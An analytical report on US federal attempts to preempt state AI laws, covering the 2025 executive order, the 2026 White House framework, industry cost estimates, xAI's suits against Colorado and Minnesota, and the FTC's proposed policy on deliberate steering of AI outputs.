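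This careful wording gives the administration its best answer to EPIC. On this view, EPIC is right that a president can't eliminate state laws, but that is irrelevant because Trump is telling federal officials to use powers they already have, not making law. The Justice Department can sue, Commerce administers grants, and the FTC enforces the ban on deception. If a state law conflicts with a federal statute, the Supremacy Clause has already displaced it, and by suing, the Justice Department would merely be asking a judge to recognize that. *Medellín* would not be an obstacle either, because Bush's memorandum set out what state courts would do, while Trump's order applies only to his own officials.

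The answer works only where the administration can name a federal law that the state has broken, but the order selects its targets by a different test. The task force is to challenge state laws "inconsistent with the policy" in section 2, which is to sustain American "global AI dominance" through a light national framework. A state law can conflict sharply with that policy and still be legal. The Supreme Court's remark in *Garcia* about the "priorities or preferences of federal officers" applies to such laws. Trump also writes of acting "until such a national standard exists", so he accepts that there isn't one yet.

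### The March 2026 framework

The legislative half of the plan arrived on March 20. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has seven parts, and the last asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The White House wants Congress to stop states from:

- regulating the development of AI, which it calls "inherently interstate" and tied to foreign policy and national security;
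- unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it;
- penalizing a developer because someone else broke the law with its model.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those against fraud and those protecting children and consumers. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and control over their own use of AI, for example in policing and schools.

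California's S.B. 53 would probably not survive this, because it applies to developers. A law like Colorado's is a harder case. Hiring is lawful without AI, so an extra duty on employers who use hiring software looks like a burden on AI use, but someone would have to decide whether the burden was undue. An ordinary ban on discrimination in hiring would stay in force either way.

The other six parts include some federal duties to replace the state ones, mostly to protect children. AI services that minors are likely to use would need reasonable age checks and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For the most capable models, the White House asks only that national-security agencies understand what these models can do and plan for the dangers. It opposes any new federal body to regulate AI, preferring existing regulators who know their industries, along with standards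 written by industry. The framework would therefore set a low ceiling on state regulation, and S.B. 53's transparency duties would disappear with no federal equivalent.

EPIC responded the same day, with Butler calling the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". EPIC's more useful criticism is that the framework's exceptions cover generally applicable laws but don't mention the privacy and AI laws that states have passed in response to new risks. Even laws that protect children could be affected. The order would have exempted "child safety protections" without qualification, but the framework lists child protection laws as examples of generally applicable laws. A court could decide either way on whether that exception covers a rule written only for chatbots.

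EPIC overstated its case when it wrote that the framework does not mention AI's use of personal data. In the framework, the White House asks Congress to affirm that existing limits on collecting children's data for training apply to AI. Adults' data gets no comparable protection, so EPIC's broader complaint about privacy is fair.

### Who is asking, and what a patchwork costs

Schruers, Butler's opponent on the December panel, leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

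On the day the framework appeared, Schruers praised its urgency and warned that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" could end up in court. Schruers doesn't mention the states or preemption in the remarks published by CCIA (2026).

When Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, CCIA's state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed it, though he has also worried publicly about a "patchwork quilt of regulations", as O'Bagy notes in an article for TechNet, another industry group. A governor can dislike the patchwork and still add to it, because no state can end it alone. This is a good argument for leaving the job to Congress.

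Purnell and Thierer cite a tracking service that found more than 1,800 AI-related measures pending in July 2026, most of them in the states. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using data updated that July. Czerniawski's four states account for 247 of the bills but only 12 of the enacted laws. Texas, Utah and North Dakota enacted 32, so Republican legislatures are clearly adding to the patchwork of state laws too. The count understates California's share because it stops before the state's busy autumn.

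Supporters of one rule also describe two different burdens. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, writes that developers will have to program their tools differently for each state and that some laws will conflict outright, but he doesn't name two enacted laws that a company couldn't obey together. Purnell and Thierer expect companies to build one version for the strictest state. If so, the country already has something close to a single national rule, and the complaint is about who wrote it. Fortune's commentary *Congress Needs an AI Framework Now* (2026) makes a similar point, saying that worry about a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because the active states are increasingly setting de facto national standards.

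Which cost matters more probably depends on what a law regulates. A company can easily show customers in Utah a different notice, but training a separate model for them would be expensive. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog criticizes the order for relying on "increasingly outdated assumptions about technological uniformity". The case for one rule is strongest for laws about developing models, and weaker for laws that require notices or impose other duties on businesses that use them.

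### The estimates

Wagener estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, including $39 billion from cheaper contracting. To get the $39 billion, he starts with $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services and assumes that uniform rules would raise contractors' use of AI by 20 percent. He then applies the 15 percent productivity gain that CCIA reports in its own research for workers who use AI, which gives savings of 3 percent of the spending.

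The remaining $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He then takes 17.3 percent of each year's gain, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects. Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of preemption, but Wagener credits preemption with the entire gain. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if the state laws stayed, yet he claims only that "most" of the benefits would arrive after 2035 in that case. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, his method would give about $56 billion.

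Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules*, published by CCIA in May 2025, put the saving at up to $269 billion. His estimate more than doubled in six months, even though he switched to a lower forecast of AI's effect on growth. In May he counted an extra $120 billion of GDP every year, while in November he let the yearly gain grow from $47 billion in 2026 to about $660 billion in 2035. Neither version measures what any state law costs.

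The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, at least starts from a particular law. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) use a Common Sense Institute study of Colorado's AI Act that projected the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. The Chamber used an economic model to extend the law's effects to the whole country. In the milder result, small businesses' AI investment slows by 0.17 percent and 92,000 jobs may be lost. The harsher result applies the institute's projected 1 percent fall in productivity, and the country loses up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. That GDP loss is about 0.15 percent of the GDP that Wagener's table shows for that year.

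This exercise assumes the same law in every state. It estimates the cost of a strict rule, and a strict federal rule would cost as much. It does not measure the cost of rules that differ between states. Crenshaw and Richards also report that New Mexico and Virginia rejected bills like Colorado's, and Colorado has since replaced its own.

Crenshaw and Richards also cite a survey of small businesses in which 65 percent worried about the cost of conflicting state and local rules, and a third said they would cut back on AI if they faced rules like those of Colorado and California. These responses reflect expectations rather than actual spending. Crenshaw and Richards put the annual cost of new California rules at nearly $16,000 for a small business there, but this includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as the rules on automated decisions.

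So the economic case rests mostly on reasoning. Differing laws plausibly cost companies money and hurt small firms most, but none of these studies compares a company's costs under fifty rules with its costs under one equally strict rule. The studies also don't contradict Butler's claim that there is no evidence of companies being unable to comply. His opponents could fairly reply that a company can comply with a law and still lose a good deal of money doing it.

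### Supporters who want Congress to do it

Many advocates of a national rule think an executive order is the wrong way to get one, or at best a stopgap. Jung, of TechFreedom, is closest to EPIC on the law. He calls Congress "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption" and says federal oversight of AI has a firm basis in policy and constitutional law. He welcomed the March framework as a shift of attention to Congress, "where it should be", although section 8 of the order had already called for a legislative proposal.

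Purnell and Thierer accept a larger role for the executive branch. They think the FTC can act against state restraints on interstate commerce, but that Congress should settle how power is divided between Washington and the states. They also fear that the FTC would end up policing speech, because its approach involves judging whether a model's answers carry undisclosed ideology. A regulator that can punish a chatbot for being too progressive can later punish one for being too conservative, so people who dislike state AI laws also have reason to dislike the FTC's approach.

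Other groups liked the order but doubted that it would last. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) commended Trump and asked Congress to make a national policy permanent. Czerniawski called the order "a bridge". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI Framework* (2025) put the final responsibility on Congress. EPIC can't treat these calls for a statute as agreement that Trump lacked the authority to issue the order, because a supporter can want a statute on the grounds that a later president could revoke the order.

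Supporters of a national rule also disagree about what Congress should do first. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for a temporary override of certain state AI laws while Congress works out a lasting framework. That request resembles the moratorium that the Senate rejected. Two months later, Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus that there should be no preemption without a national framework. This position leaves room for a compromise with people who share EPIC's concerns, since it accepts that federal rules have to replace the state ones.

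Jung doubts that a bargain will come soon. He calls Congress gridlocked and says a patchwork "seems inevitable". He does not think lawsuits can substitute for one, because challengers have to prove each law unconstitutional.

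## Can the Justice Department defeat state AI laws in court?

A lawsuit is the only tool in the December 2025 order that could end a state AI law outright. Butler doubted that the Justice Department could bring one. In his view, the United States lacks standing to challenge current state AI laws because they do not cause it an injury that entitles it to sue. He also thought it had no cause of action, the legal right to ask a court for a remedy. He sees the order's grounds for a challenge mainly as defenses for a company that a state is suing. He predicted that the department would join companies' cases, as it had done earlier in 2025 in a dispute over California's emissions standards, but wrote that it would have no special power to influence the court.

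### When the United States can sue a state

Butler's statement is too broad for preemption claims. In 2010, the federal government sued Arizona over the immigration law that made unauthorized work a crime. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted three of the four disputed provisions, and no justice objected that the government was the wrong plaintiff. The Trump administration also sues states directly. Law360's *DOJ Sues DC, 3 More States Over Immigrant In-State Tuition* reports that the administration's suits over tuition for unauthorized immigrants have targeted more than two dozen state laws.

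Those suits relied on federal statutes, such as a 1996 law that restricts tuition benefits for unauthorized immigrants. If the department sued California over S.B. 53, a judge would probably accept that it had standing, but would then ask which federal statute S.B. 53 conflicts with. EPIC would do better to argue that there is no federal AI statute than that the department lacks standing.

Butler has a stronger argument where the department wants to enforce other people's constitutional rights. In 1979 it sued Philadelphia over police brutality, and a federal appeals court ruled the next year that the department had no authority to sue over violations of residents' Fourteenth Amendment rights. In 2021 it sued Texas over a ban on most abortions. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the United States could bring such a suit, heard argument, and then dismissed the case without deciding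 the question.

Congress has provided a partial way around this problem for equal protection claims. Under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2, the attorney general may join a suit that someone else has brought over a denial of equal protection based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The attorney general must certify that the case is of general public importance, and the government can then win the same remedy as if it had started the suit. xAI brought such a suit in April 2026.

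### xAI's case against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, S.B. 24-205, covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about education, jobs, loans, health care, housing, insurance, legal services or government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Deployers also had to adopt a risk-management policy, assess each system's impact and notify the people it affected. Developers had to document a system's risks for deployers and tell the attorney general if they discovered that the system had probably caused discrimination. A violation could cost $20,000.

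An exemption in the act that became important in court let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which employers can use to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use to process documents. It sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company relies most heavily on the First Amendment. Its central argument is that Grok's answers are speech, and that the act would force xAI to change them to fit Colorado's views on fairness. It adds that users have their own right to receive the unaltered answers. It also argues that Colorado was taking sides, because the diversity exemption permits one kind of unequal treatment while the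 rest of the act penalizes others. Finally, it objects to the disclosure duties as compelled speech, and suggests that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results.

The argument about Grok's answers reads the act somewhat too broadly. Colorado was regulating decisions about jobs and loans, and an employer can't defend a discriminatory rejection by arguing that the rejection letter is speech. xAI has a better point about developers, because their duty of care reached beyond the employer's decision to the design of a general-purpose chatbot that people also use to write emails.

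The objection to the disclosures is probably stronger. xAI cites a 2024 appeals court decision involving California and a 2025 decision by Colorado's federal trial court as examples of courts applying strict scrutiny to rules that make companies disclose particular content. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal, and few laws pass. Many state AI laws require disclosure, so a victory for xAI on this point could endanger more of them than a victory on discrimination.

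### The government's equal protection claim

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. It was the department's first intervention against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Weiser didn't oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. His order, listed in the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, relies on the 1964 act, which required the court to let the government in because xAI had made an equal protection claim and the acting attorney general had certified the case's importance. The department could not have used the act if xAI had sued only over free speech.

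The department left xAI's other claims alone. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarizes its two counts, both under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The main one goes like this:

1. Colorado made companies answerable for unequal results between groups, even unintended ones.
2. Models inevitably produce some differences between groups, so a company that fears liability has to look for them and remove them.
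3. To remove them, it has to take account of race, sex or religion when it builds or adjusts the model.
4. Jobs and university places are limited, so raising one group's chances lowers another's, and doing that on purpose is intentional discrimination.
5. A state that pressures companies into discriminating has itself denied people equal protection.

The third step is the most doubtful. Suppose a lender discovers that its software marks down applicants from certain zip codes, even though zip codes predict little about who repays. It can drop that variable for everyone, which narrows the gap between racial groups without treating any applicant differently because of race. Colorado could also have pointed to the word "unlawful" in the act's definition and argued that the act covered only disparities that other laws already forbid. The government replied, in a passage quoted by the Civil Rights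 Litigation Clearinghouse, that deployers would have to correct their systems "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". Without such a finding, a cautious company would probably overcorrect.

The same reasoning would threaten part of federal civil rights law. Since 1971, the Supreme Court has read the federal ban on job discrimination to cover tests that screen out one group disproportionately and serve no business need. Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that the Court would eventually have to decide whether such rules conflict with equal protection, and it still hasn't. A trial judge might be reluctant to settle such a large question in a case about a Colorado law that had not yet taken effect.

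The department's other count attacks the diversity exemption. Proskauer (2026), a law firm that advises employers, quotes the government's complaint that Colorado's act "expressly authorizes intentional differential treatment". The exemption's wording makes this claim easier to argue. But the exemption did not excuse anyone from other discrimination laws, and a judge who found it unconstitutional could have struck it out and left the rest of the act in force.

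None of these claims involves preemption. The challengers relied only on the Constitution, so they could have blocked Colorado's act without a federal AI rule and left no rule in its place.

But constitutional victories would not give the administration the single national standard it wants. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, and the federal government also owes people equal protection. If Colorado may not force xAI to describe how it manages bias, Congress probably may not either. A series of such rulings would leave companies with fewer rules, whether state or federal.

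### A pause by agreement

The court did not hear either of the challengers' arguments. On the day the department intervened, all three parties asked the court to suspend the case. StateScoop (2026) quotes their motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to write rules under the act until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until the rules were finished. Legislators might replace the act before then.

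Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on April 27. The *Minute Order* (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) bars Weiser from starting an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The injunction would block the law while the lawsuit continues, and xAI must request it within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

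Lawyers have read the order differently. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, while *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the state would not enforce the act at all. The order's text favors the broader reading because it does not limit the bar on enforcement to xAI.

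Chung gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and did not consider whether the act was constitutional. The official defending the act had also publicly called it "really problematic" eight months earlier. An attorney general who believed in the law might have fought, and the administration can't expect every state to be so accommodating.

### Why Colorado rewrote its law

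Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, S.B. 26-189, on May 14, twenty days after the department intervened. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) names Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the original act, as its first sponsor. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) compares the two laws in detail:

| | S.B. 24-205 (2024) | S.B. 26-189 (2026) |
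|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that make an important decision or are a substantial factor in it | Any technology that processes personal data and materially influences such a decision |
| Discrimination | A duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; the state's existing discrimination laws apply |
| Developers | Tell deployers about uses, limits, data governance and risks of discrimination | Tell deployers about uses, limits, risks and kinds of training data |
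| Deployers | Risk-management policy, impact assessments, annual reviews in some cases, and notices | Notices before use, and information after a decision goes against someone |
| Effective date | June 30, 2026, after a delay; replaced before then | January 1, 2027 |

The new law is broader in one respect, since it can cover ordinary scoring software that nobody would call AI, but it is weaker in most others. It no longer covers legal services, and it exempts many routine uses. A person who loses out because of an automated decision can still ask for the data, correct mistakes and have a human review the decision. The attorney general normally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

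EPIC objects most to the loss of the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The old act would have made companies look for problems before anyone was harmed, but now they mostly have to explain themselves afterward. EPIC also fairly criticizes the new law for not letting individuals sue, though the rewrite didn't take that right away, because they couldn't have sued under the old act either.

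The federal government may not deserve credit for this retreat, because the doubts within Colorado were already two years old. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the original act in May 2024. Weeks later he, Weiser and Rodriguez announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025, Polis and Weiser asked legislators to delay the act until January 2027, and in a special session that August, legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. xAI lists these episodes in its complaint to show that even Colorado's leaders thought the act was flawed, but they are also good evidence that xAI's suit did not start the rewrite.

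The bill came from a group of technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and others that Polis had convened by mid-October 2025, before Trump signed the order. *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination* reports that the group also included labor organizations and worked well into the 2026 session. After the group reached what Klamann calls a "fragile peace", its members pleaded with legislators not to change the main points, and legislators largely complied. Rodriguez called the result a bill "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with".

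Federal pressure may have helped legislators reach a deal. When xAI sued, the session had about five weeks left and nobody had introduced a bill to amend the act. But legislators also faced the June 30 deadline, and Chung's order removed some of the urgency by halting enforcement. On this evidence, the suit and the intervention at most helped bring about a change that Colorado's leaders already wanted. The effect of the wider federal campaign is harder to isolate, because the final months of negotiation took place after Trump had singled out the act for criticism.

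### What is left of the case

Klamann thought the rewrite made xAI's suit moot, meaning the court no longer had a live dispute to decide, and EPIC thought it might end some or all of the claims. But the case was still open as of November 16, 2026, when the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no injunction request, no ruling on the constitutional claims and no dismissal. The only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

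Although no judge has decided the case, it still has a practical effect because the pause on enforcement applies to the replacement law. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on August 11, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets a public hearing for October 26. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction. Unless the court changes its order, S.B. 26-189 could take effect on January 1 while Weiser's office still has no power to enforce it. Companies would benefit because violations during the pause would stay exempt from enforcement even after it ended.

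xAI may also have something left to argue about. The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination has gone, and with it the main target of the equal protection claim. But, as Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) explains, developers must still supply documentation to deployers, so xAI could amend its complaint and pursue the claim about compelled speech. (The FTC has a separate theory that federal law may preempt the new version.)

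### Interstate commerce after the pork decision

xAI's complaint included another argument that the Justice Department did not adopt, even though the December 2025 order names it as a ground for challenging state laws. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

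xAI has no offices in Colorado. It argues that the act reached AI development and use anywhere in the country as long as a decision affected one Colorado resident. This is a legal version of the complaint about the "Sacramento effect".

The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from elsewhere, so the costs fell mainly on out-of-state farmers. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. The Court rejected that rule because many ordinary state laws change how people behave in other states. A company that wants to sell in California may therefore have to follow California's rules, even if that means changing how it operates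 in Iowa.

The decision left open a narrower argument against laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. xAI framed its claim to fit that argument, alleging that Colorado was "directly regulating" activity entirely outside its borders. But the act protected Colorado residents and applied to companies doing business there, and xAI says that Grok has many registered users in the state. A court would probably find a sufficient connection to Colorado in most cases. xAI's best example would be a Colorado resident who applies for a job in another state, where the employer makes the decision and the developer built the software.

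xAI also asked for a balancing test from an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this too, but the justices could not agree on why. Six of them still accepted that courts can apply the test to laws that treat local and outside businesses alike, and four would have let the producers' claim go ahead. The argument therefore survives, but it needs evidence of cost. Barnes & Thornburg report xAI's contention that it might have to retrain its models for the whole country. If xAI could prove that, it would have a serious claim.

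After a victory of this kind, Congress could still pass a law allowing states to regulate AI in the way the court had forbidden. Congress can permit states to burden interstate commerce, though it can't permit them to violate the First Amendment.

### California and Minnesota

xAI has had worse luck when judges have ruled. In December 2025 it sued over A.B. 2013, a California law that makes developers publish information about the data they use to train AI systems. The trial court in this case, *xAI v. Bonta*, denied a preliminary injunction, and Cooper and colleagues reported in late April 2026 that xAI's appeal was pending before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Denying an injunction does not decide the whole case, but California could enforce the law in the meantime. The ruling is also a reason for caution about xAI's claim that disclosure rules are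 unconstitutional.

The department's next known step after Colorado was in Minnesota. Legislators there banned "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn ordinary pictures of people into sexual images. Only one legislator across both chambers voted against the ban. Whoever runs a website or app can face a penalty of up to $500,000, even if they did not know what a user was doing. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment.

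This time the department didn't become a party. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that on August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views on someone else's case. The department took no position on the injunction, but it argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Neither point establishes preemption by itself, since the federal law may only set a minimum that states can exceed.

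The choice of case is also hard to reconcile with the administration's promise to protect "kid safety". Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, says people have used nudification apps to make child sexual abuse material. But the order's child safety exemption does not cover lawsuits.

Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on September 4, and the law took effect despite the department's support for xAI. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*). He also held it against xAI that the company had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. CBS News gives the same two reasons. They concern the injunction more than the First Amendment itself, so xAI could still win later.

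By early December 2026, the department did not appear to have filed its own suit against any state AI law. The AI Litigation Task Force's role in the cases the department joined is also unclear. Cooper and colleagues noted that the department's announcement of the Colorado intervention did not mention the task force, although they thought the intervention could well be a result of Trump's order. The announcement (Justice Department, 2026) quotes the heads of the department's Civil Rights and Civil Divisions, who object to "woke DEI ideology" and to barriers to innovation.

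In November the department set up another AI task force with a different job. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

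## Can the FTC's rule against deception displace state AI laws?

The Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds and named no federal statute that overrides it. The Federal Trade Commission has named one, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If the FTC is right, Section 5 already overrides some state AI laws, and EPIC is wrong that the administration has no statute to rely on.

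The FTC (2026) announced on July 1 that its commissioners had voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and comments were due by July 31. Trump's order had set a deadline of March 11 for the statement. By July, Colorado had replaced the law Trump complained about, and some observers had assumed the FTC was dropping the matter, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

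### From advertising to preemption

The FTC still judges deception by a test it published in 1983. A company deceives people if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. Many AI cases fit this test easily. For example, the FTC has acted against companies that claimed, without good evidence, that their AI could replace a lawyer or detect weapons.

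The new proposal reaches past such claims to the way a company designs its model. The FTC gets from advertising to preemption in four steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Users reasonably expect that.
2. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal misleads those users.
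3. The steering can be deceptive even if the company did it to obey a state law.
4. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with the purpose of Section 5, so federal law impliedly preempts it.

The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. It also can't easily claim the whole field of consumer protection, because every state has consumer protection laws and the FTC often works with the states to enforce them. The remaining argument is conflict preemption, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains.

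The theory covers only deliberate steering. The FTC doesn't consider a hallucination, something a model makes up because of the technology's limits, a violation by itself. A company's motive for steering doesn't matter, even if it is good.

The FTC's general rule is about state laws that *require* deception, but the FTC makes a weaker claim about its example, Colorado. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC says Colorado's act may *pressure* companies to suppress accuracy in order to avoid liability for unequal results. The press release says the law appears "to coerce" them. But a company under pressure can still tell its customers what it is doing.

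### What users expect

The FTC's evidence about users is thin. The agency quotes slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". It also cites a report that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

The most thorough criticism comes from Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and wrote in a personal capacity. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), he calls much of this language puffery, the legal term for boasts that nobody takes literally. When an advertisement only implies a claim and the meaning isn't clear from the ad itself, the FTC's own rules call for outside evidence such as consumer surveys, but the FTC offers none. The 90 percent figure shows that people rely on the answers,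 but not what they believe about the goals behind them. People rarely check a pharmacist's work either, but that doesn't mean they think the pharmacist ignores the law.

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) makes a weaker objection. It points out that the companies' terms include warnings about errors. OpenAI, for example, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". But a warning about mistakes doesn't disclose deliberate steering, and the FTC has already set honest mistakes aside.

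The proposal also treats some hidden goals more leniently than others. The FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. It exempts companies' cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Its examples of improper steering are "equity", correcting "historical injustices", avoiding disparate impact and "left-wing ideology". But an undisclosed safety rule can also keep a user from getting what she asked for. Sayyed argues that the FTC must require disclosure in both situations or in neither, unless it has evidence that users expect one and not the other. The FTC admits in a footnote that the exact line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw".

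This selectivity creates a First Amendment problem, which worried commenters who otherwise agree on little. The digital rights group EFF (2026), in joint comments with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, objected that the FTC would become "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that state AI laws threaten free speech, but asks it to be restrained about its own powers. ICLE compares chatbot answers to search results, which several trial courts have protected as a kind of editorial judgment. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the comparison holds.

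The speech problem also affects preemption, because a state law can conflict with Section 5 only where Section 5 validly applies. If the First Amendment stops the FTC from punishing a chatbot's political slant, a state law that encourages the slant doesn't conflict with any federal duty, though it may well be unconstitutional.

### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants by how likely they are to stay for two years. Testing shows that it recommends 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. The rates differ because the software lowers scores for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women in this pool. This is a disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral works against one group. The company worries about liability in Colorado and removes employment gaps from the model.

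Whether addressing bias makes a model less accurate depends on the facts. If the gaps never predicted much and the model had picked up a chance pattern in its training data, the scores will be as good as before, or better, and nobody has suppressed anything. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

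Or the gaps may have predicted something. If the old model was right about 80 percent of applicants and the new one is right about 78 percent, the FTC has a case to make. An employer who bought "our most accurate predictions" received slightly worse ones than the developer could have supplied, and the developer did not tell the employer why. Employers might well care about two points of accuracy. In a passage that ICLE quotes, the FTC predicts that companies will pursue "so-called 'equity'" and hide "the loss of accuracy". Some of the FTC's critics write as though this trade-off never occurs, which is too optimistic.

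But it is hard to blame Colorado for the silence. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the provision that worries the FTC, under which an AI company can be liable for discrimination that results from its customers' use of the product. That gives the developer a reason to change the software, but no reason to hide the change from the employer, who may be glad to hear of it.

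The employer may even have asked for the change to comply with the disparate-impact rule in federal job discrimination law. If a secret adjustment is deceptive when a developer makes it to comply with Colorado law, it is also deceptive when made to comply with federal law. The natural conclusion is that the developer should have told its customer, not that Section 5 displaces federal civil rights law.

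### Would disclosure cure it?

The FTC partly agrees. In a paragraph in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it says that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about its model's aims. The company must make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those users asked for or would expect. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, because the FTC wants disclaimers to be as "persistent and prominent" as the impression they correct.

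The developer of the hiring tool can easily avoid deceiving employers by writing in the sales material and on the results page: "We adjust these scores to reduce differences between men and women. This can make them slightly less accurate." The employer then knows what it is buying, and the developer has obeyed both Colorado and the FTC. Colorado's new law already requires developers to send employers documentation about a tool's limits and risks, which could include this statement.

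Sayyed thinks this defeats the preemption claim. Deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, so the company can fix it by changing what it says. ICLE, which favors a national AI framework, reaches nearly the same conclusion, saying it knows of no state AI law that makes obeying the FTC Act impossible.

In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), by contrast, companies could not obey both state and federal law. Patients sued generic drug makers under state law for failing to give stronger warnings. Federal rules barred those companies from changing their labels on their own, so the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claims. An AI company faces no such rule, so it can add the warning now, as the FTC is urging it to do.

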